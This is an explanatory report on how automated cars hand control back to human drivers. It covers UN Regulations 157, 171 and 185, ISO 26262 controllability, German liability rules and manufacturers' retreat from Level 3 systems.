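Suppose engineers prove that a handover fails at most once in a million times when the driver fits their model, but one driver in 1,000 does not. They can then guarantee only that at most about one handover in 1,000 will fail. Proving a failure rate a hundred times lower for drivers who fit the model would hardly change that guarantee. To improve it, they would have to include more kinds of driver in the model or show that the car stays safe when the model is wrong.

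Better models can make the second term smaller, but they can't make a response certain. Suppose that, in the 2021 model by Calinescu and colleagues, alerts bring an inattentive driver back to full attention after five seconds on average. The chance that the driver is still inattentive after t seconds is then e^(−t/5), which is 5% after 15 seconds, 0.25% after 30, and about six in a million after a minute. This chance never reaches zero, so even a driver who fits the model perfectly has no maximum response time.

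Audible alerts, practice and monitoring can make late responses much rarer, and shared control may help drivers once they have responded. But a driver who has had a stroke may not respond to any alert, even if it comes early and the driver is well trained. Engineers can't guarantee that a driver will respond within a given time, but they can limit how long the car waits before it begins a minimal risk manoeuvre.

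## What do current rules and products ask of the person at the wheel?

UN rules for conditional automation require the car to prompt the driver to take over and, if the driver doesn't respond, to stop by itself. Under the UN rules for partial automation, the driver stays responsible for driving throughout.

### What happens when the car calls the driver

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h without further input from the driver. The original version had a limit of 60 km/h. The systems may operate only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. According to the United Nations treaty record, the regulation took effect in January 2021 and has 57 parties.

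The system can switch on only if the driver is in the seat, belted and available to take over, and the car keeps checking this afterwards. If the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the belt, the car must issue a takeover request.

To count as available, the driver has to show at least two separate signs of being alert within 30 seconds, such as blinking, deliberately moving the head or using the controls. If the car detects fewer than two, it warns the driver immediately. If the warning continues for 15 seconds, the car must issue a takeover request. The car checks whether the driver could respond and doesn't require them to watch the road, so someone absorbed in a film would pass.

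Suppose a driver falls asleep just after showing both signs, and the manufacturer uses all the time the regulation allows for these checks. The car warns the driver after 30 seconds, issues the request 15 seconds later, and may begin to stop 10 seconds after that. By then it has driven for 55 seconds, or about two kilometres at 130 km/h, with nobody fit to take over.

For an event that the car knows about in advance, such as its motorway exit, the car must issue the takeover request early enough to wait, get no response and still stop before the exit. A car that holds 130 km/h during a ten-second wait covers 361 metres, then another 163 metres while braking at 4 metres per second squared, so it must issue the request at least 524 metres before the exit. For unexpected events, such as roadworks or missing lane markings, it must issue the request as soon as it detects them, so the amount of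 notice depends on how far ahead its sensors can detect them.

| Time | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| Start of the request | Show a visual signal, add a sound or a vibration, and keep driving |
| Within 4 seconds | Strengthen the warning and include one the driver can feel, unless the car is standing still |
| After 10 seconds at the earliest | Begin a minimal risk manoeuvre if the driver has not taken over |
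| During the manoeuvre | Turn on the hazard lights and slow down, normally at no more than 4 m/s² |
| After stopping | Switch the system off and stay put until the driver acts |

The car must stop where it can best reduce the risk in the circumstances. A system that drives faster than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre, which may allow it to reach the hard shoulder. A slower system may stop in its lane.

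Ten seconds is more than three times the average takeover time in experiments, although the drivers who had been napping needed longer. The regulation sets ten seconds as a minimum but sets no maximum, so the manufacturer decides how much longer the car waits. After a severe failure, such as a loss of power, the car may begin the manoeuvre immediately.

### The machine as the last backup

Under this regulation, much less depends on the driver who was answering messages behind the broken-down lorry. The system must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane at any speed at which it operates. It must also brake as hard as necessary when a collision is imminent, such as when a ladder falls off a van. If the driver never looks up from the phone, the car should stop with its hazard lights on, so the driver is needed mainly to get it past the lorry.

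The driver is therefore the first backup, but if the driver doesn't take over, the car has to stop itself. A safety proof has to cover that automatic stop, from wherever the car is, as well as the handover.

The system is a weaker backup in two situations. After a severe failure, it may no longer be able to meet the regulation's requirements, and it only has to "aim at" a safe transition to the driver. The regulation also requires the system to recognise every situation in which it must hand over control, but if it misses one, it will neither call the driver nor begin to stop.

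An automatic stop also doesn't help a driver who takes over in time and then loses control. In the earlier invented example, an automatic stop that kept the car safe in 49 of every 50 late takeovers would lower the bound only from 3.1 to about 2.1 failures per 1,000 handovers. Nearly all the remaining risk would come from drivers who had taken over in time.

The regulation gives these drivers some protection. If a driver responds to the request only by holding the wheel, the car hands over control only once the driver's gaze or head movement suggests they are paying attention to the driving. The car may weaken or ignore a driver's input that would cause an imminent collision. Emergency braking stays on after the handover, and the car may phase out its steering support gradually. But it must not switch automatically to another function that keeps steering or controlling the speed, so the driver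 soon has to do both.

### The rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted much broader rules for automated driving systems. The rules come in two versions, which AUTOCRYPT says have the same technical requirements. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicle types and recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 is for the parties to a separate agreement, including the United States.

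In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News expected the rules to enter into force in about a month, but Regulation 185 will take longer. In its official notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months to object, and the regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth do. The global regulation has no direct force in any country. Each party is expected to start bringing all or part of it into national law, and must explain why in writing if it can't (NHTSA, *Notice and Request for Comment*, 2026).

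The broader rules keep the same order of backups as Regulation 157. According to AUTOCRYPT, a feature that needs a fallback user must check that this person is ready before handing over control. If nobody is available or the person doesn't respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", meaning a safe and controlled state. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) reports that in April 2026 SAE proposed guidance that features with and without a fallback user must both aim to stop in a safe location. Under that guidance, a manufacturer could not justify a less safe stop on the grounds that someone was in the driver's seat.

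Officials are still working out what "ready" means. Draft guidance listed by GlobalAutoRegs divides the places a driver should look into zones, such as the windscreen, the mirrors and the instrument display. Looking at one zone could be enough in some situations. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed stricter tests in autumn 2026, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs. These would require the person to be in a position to operate the controls and to have responded appropriately to the handover.

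They also want the system to reduce its control gradually and to take back full control if the person isn't driving safely. If there is too little time for a handover, the car would have to reach a safe state without attempting one. With these changes, the system would also back up drivers who respond in time but drive badly. However, it would have to judge the person's driving correctly in a situation it may have handed over because it couldn't cope.

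Responding to police instructions is one fallback role that suits people well. Under guidance proposed by the UK, a car that receives such instructions may hand over to its fallback user, who could then follow an officer waving traffic towards an exit.

### What a safety case has to show

A manufacturer must submit a safety case to get a system approved. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes this as a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) quotes a UN session report saying the new rules rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring after sale than on strict tests with pass marks.

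A manufacturer that relies on a fallback user will therefore need evidence about people. Under the draft guidance from spring 2026, test participants should reflect the people likely to use the system, not just the manufacturer's own engineers. The guidance also encourages manufacturers to explain how they chose the number of participants. But in the part on testing the fallback response, the European Commission's revision dropped references to user numbers and to statistical methods for choosing a sample size. This leaves a lot to the assessor's judgement.

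The draft requires the system to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, argued that this means little without objective criteria for measuring it. It also warned that in the US, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, a safety case could become a paperwork exercise without independent review.

Consumer Reports asked that crash reports state whether the system had issued a takeover request or begun an automatic stop, and that manufacturers report the distance driven with the automation on. This information would help regulators see how often handovers go wrong, although they would also need to know how many takeover requests ended without a crash.

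### Responsible throughout

UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), on driver assistance, gives the person at the wheel a much larger role in safety. The system may steer, control the vehicle's speed and start some manoeuvres itself, but the driver must supervise it all the time. The regulation acknowledges that the system won't recognise every situation or always obey local traffic rules, and relies on the driver's continued involvement to compensate.

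| | Regulation 157, conditional automation | Regulation 171, partial automation |
|---|---|---|
| What does the car check? | Whether the driver could take over | Whether the driver's hands are on the wheel, eyes are on the road, or both |
| What if the driver ignores the warnings? | The car stops | The car stops |
| Who has to deal with a hazard the system isn't designed to handle? | The system, at least until the driver takes over | The driver, with or without a warning |

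Both regulations require the car to stop if the driver ignores its warnings, so in that case the car acts as a backup even for a Level 2 driver. But the stop depends on the car detecting a problem with the driver, and UNECE accepts that monitoring systems can't directly assess whether the driver is mentally engaged in driving.

UNECE acknowledges that drivers may supervise less as a system gets better, and may even treat it as fully automated. It requires manufacturers to provide educational material and avoid misleading names, but concedes it can't guarantee that drivers will read or understand the material.

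### How much credit does a driver get?

Regulation 171 defines "controllability" as a measure of the probability that harm can be avoided once a hazardous condition occurs. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, grades this probability by the share of drivers or other road users who are expected to avoid harm. Engineers combine this grade with how severe the harm could be and how often the car is in a situation where a fault would be dangerous to set a safety level from A to D, where D requires the most rigorous development.

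| Controllability class | Expected to avoid harm | Safety level for a life-threatening fault in a common situation |
|---|---|---|
| C1, simply controllable | 99% or more | B |
| C2, normally controllable | 90% to 99% | C |
| C3, difficult to control or uncontrollable | Less than 90% | D |

A human can therefore lower the required level by one or two steps. For random hardware faults, the standard's target is less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours at level D, and less than one in 10 million at levels B and C. Moving from D to C allows ten times as many dangerous failures. If one driver in ten then fails to avoid harm, the rate of harm is still less than one in 100 million hours.

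This is a reasonable way to share the work between electronics and drivers, but it assumes only that drivers are reliable most of the time, and a proof would need them to be much more reliable than that. The evidence can also be thin. For class C2, the standard accepts a test in which 20 people all cope, although this can't rule out a failure rate above 10%. To show with 95% confidence that 99% of drivers would cope, a test would need 299 people and no failures.

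More than a quarter of the drivers in Gothenburg crashed, which would put that situation in class C3. This comparison is only an illustration, because the standard covers malfunctions and those drivers faced a known system limitation. At Level 3, engineers would find it hard to justify relying much on a driver who is reading when the steering suddenly fails, so they have to build more reliable or duplicated electronics, which add to the cost of the car.

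### Who answers for a crash?

When responsibility passes between a driver and an automated system, someone has to establish which was driving. Cars approved under Regulation 157 must therefore record the interactions between the two.

German law gives the driver some responsibility even while a Level 3 system is driving. Section 1b of the Road Traffic Act lets drivers turn their attention away from traffic, but they must stay ready to take over without delay when the system prompts them or when obvious circumstances show that it can no longer be used as intended. A driver absorbed in a film might miss such circumstances, so a court may have to decide what should have been obvious to a driver who was allowed to look away.

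Mercedes accepted full responsibility for accidents that happened while its Level 3 system was driving, according to 凤凰网's *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026), a Chinese news report. With the Level 2 system that replaced it, responsibility stays with the driver.

### Level 3 cars in late 2026

The Mercedes system, Drive Pilot, won German approval at the end of 2021 and reached Nevada and California in 2023. Drivers could watch videos or play games, but only in congested motorway traffic, in clear daytime weather and on roads with detailed maps. The top speed of 64 km/h in the Chinese report was the American limit. Germany approved a version for 95 km/h in December 2024.

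| Maker | Top speed of its Level 3 system | Latest position |
|---|---|---|
| Mercedes | 64 km/h in the US, 95 km/h in Germany | Dropped from the new S-Class and the updated EQS |
| BMW | 60 km/h | Not offered on the updated 7 Series |
| Stellantis | 60 km/h | Shelved before it went on sale |
| Changan and Arcfox | 50 and 80 km/h | Approved for trials in China in December 2025 |

Drive Pilot cost €5,000 to €9,000 in Germany and $2,500 a year in the US, and customers seldom used it. Mercedes's technology chief, Jörg Burzer, said that being first with a technology doesn't mean it meets customers' needs. Mercedes now plans to go directly to Level 4, which Burzer expects to enter production after 2030. It is already testing Level 4 robotaxis based on the S-Class in Abu Dhabi.

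BMW blames weak demand but is still developing Level 3, Padeanu (2026) reports in *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving*. In the meantime, it will extend its Level 2 system to city and country roads in Germany from 2027, according to Chilton (2026) in *BMWs Will Tackle City Streets Without Your Help Next Year*. Stellantis, which owns Peugeot and Jeep, announced in February 2025 that its Level 3 system was ready for use, but later put it aside because of cost, technical difficulty and uncertain demand, according to 凤凰网's *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026).

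### Should manufacturers skip Level 3?

Manufacturers have strong commercial reasons to skip Level 3. They have to pay for extra sensors, duplicated systems and more testing, and take on legal risk, while the customer gets a Level 3 feature that works mainly in traffic jams. A Level 2 system works on far more roads, and the driver remains liable. The second Chinese report cites a forecast by the consultancy Capgemini that the world market for driver assistance will grow from $24 billion in 2026 to $100 billion in the early 2030s.

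Building a Level 3 car also takes much of the engineering work needed for Level 4, because the car already has to avoid collisions and stop by itself. On top of that, its designers have to build driver monitoring, design the handover and allow for people who take over badly. A car that never hands over in an emergency avoids those problems, but it has to keep driving in many more situations, because passengers won't accept a car that stops whenever it meets roadworks. Robotaxi companies still employ remote staff to help with difficult cases.

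The case for keeping Level 3 depends partly on what replaces it. Drivers who could have read in a traffic jam under Level 3 now have to supervise a Level 2 system, and Level 4 cars from Mercedes are at least four years away. UNECE warns that drivers may supervise less as the automation improves, whereas a Level 3 car doesn't need supervision as long as it detects when it is reaching its limits.

Low speed made Level 3 unattractive to customers, but it also makes the automatic stop much easier. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, a car needs about 35 metres to stop from 60 km/h, compared with 163 metres from 130 km/h. In a traffic jam, the cars behind are also moving slowly. A manufacturer could therefore offer Level 3 in jams with a fairly strong safety argument, even if it couldn't yet do so at motorway speeds.

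The safety argument for replacing Level 3 with Level 2 looks weak, at least for traffic jams. The reasons given for the change are mostly commercial, and it makes safety depend more on the person at the wheel. There isn't yet enough crash data to settle the question, because few cars had Level 3 and their owners seldom switched it on.
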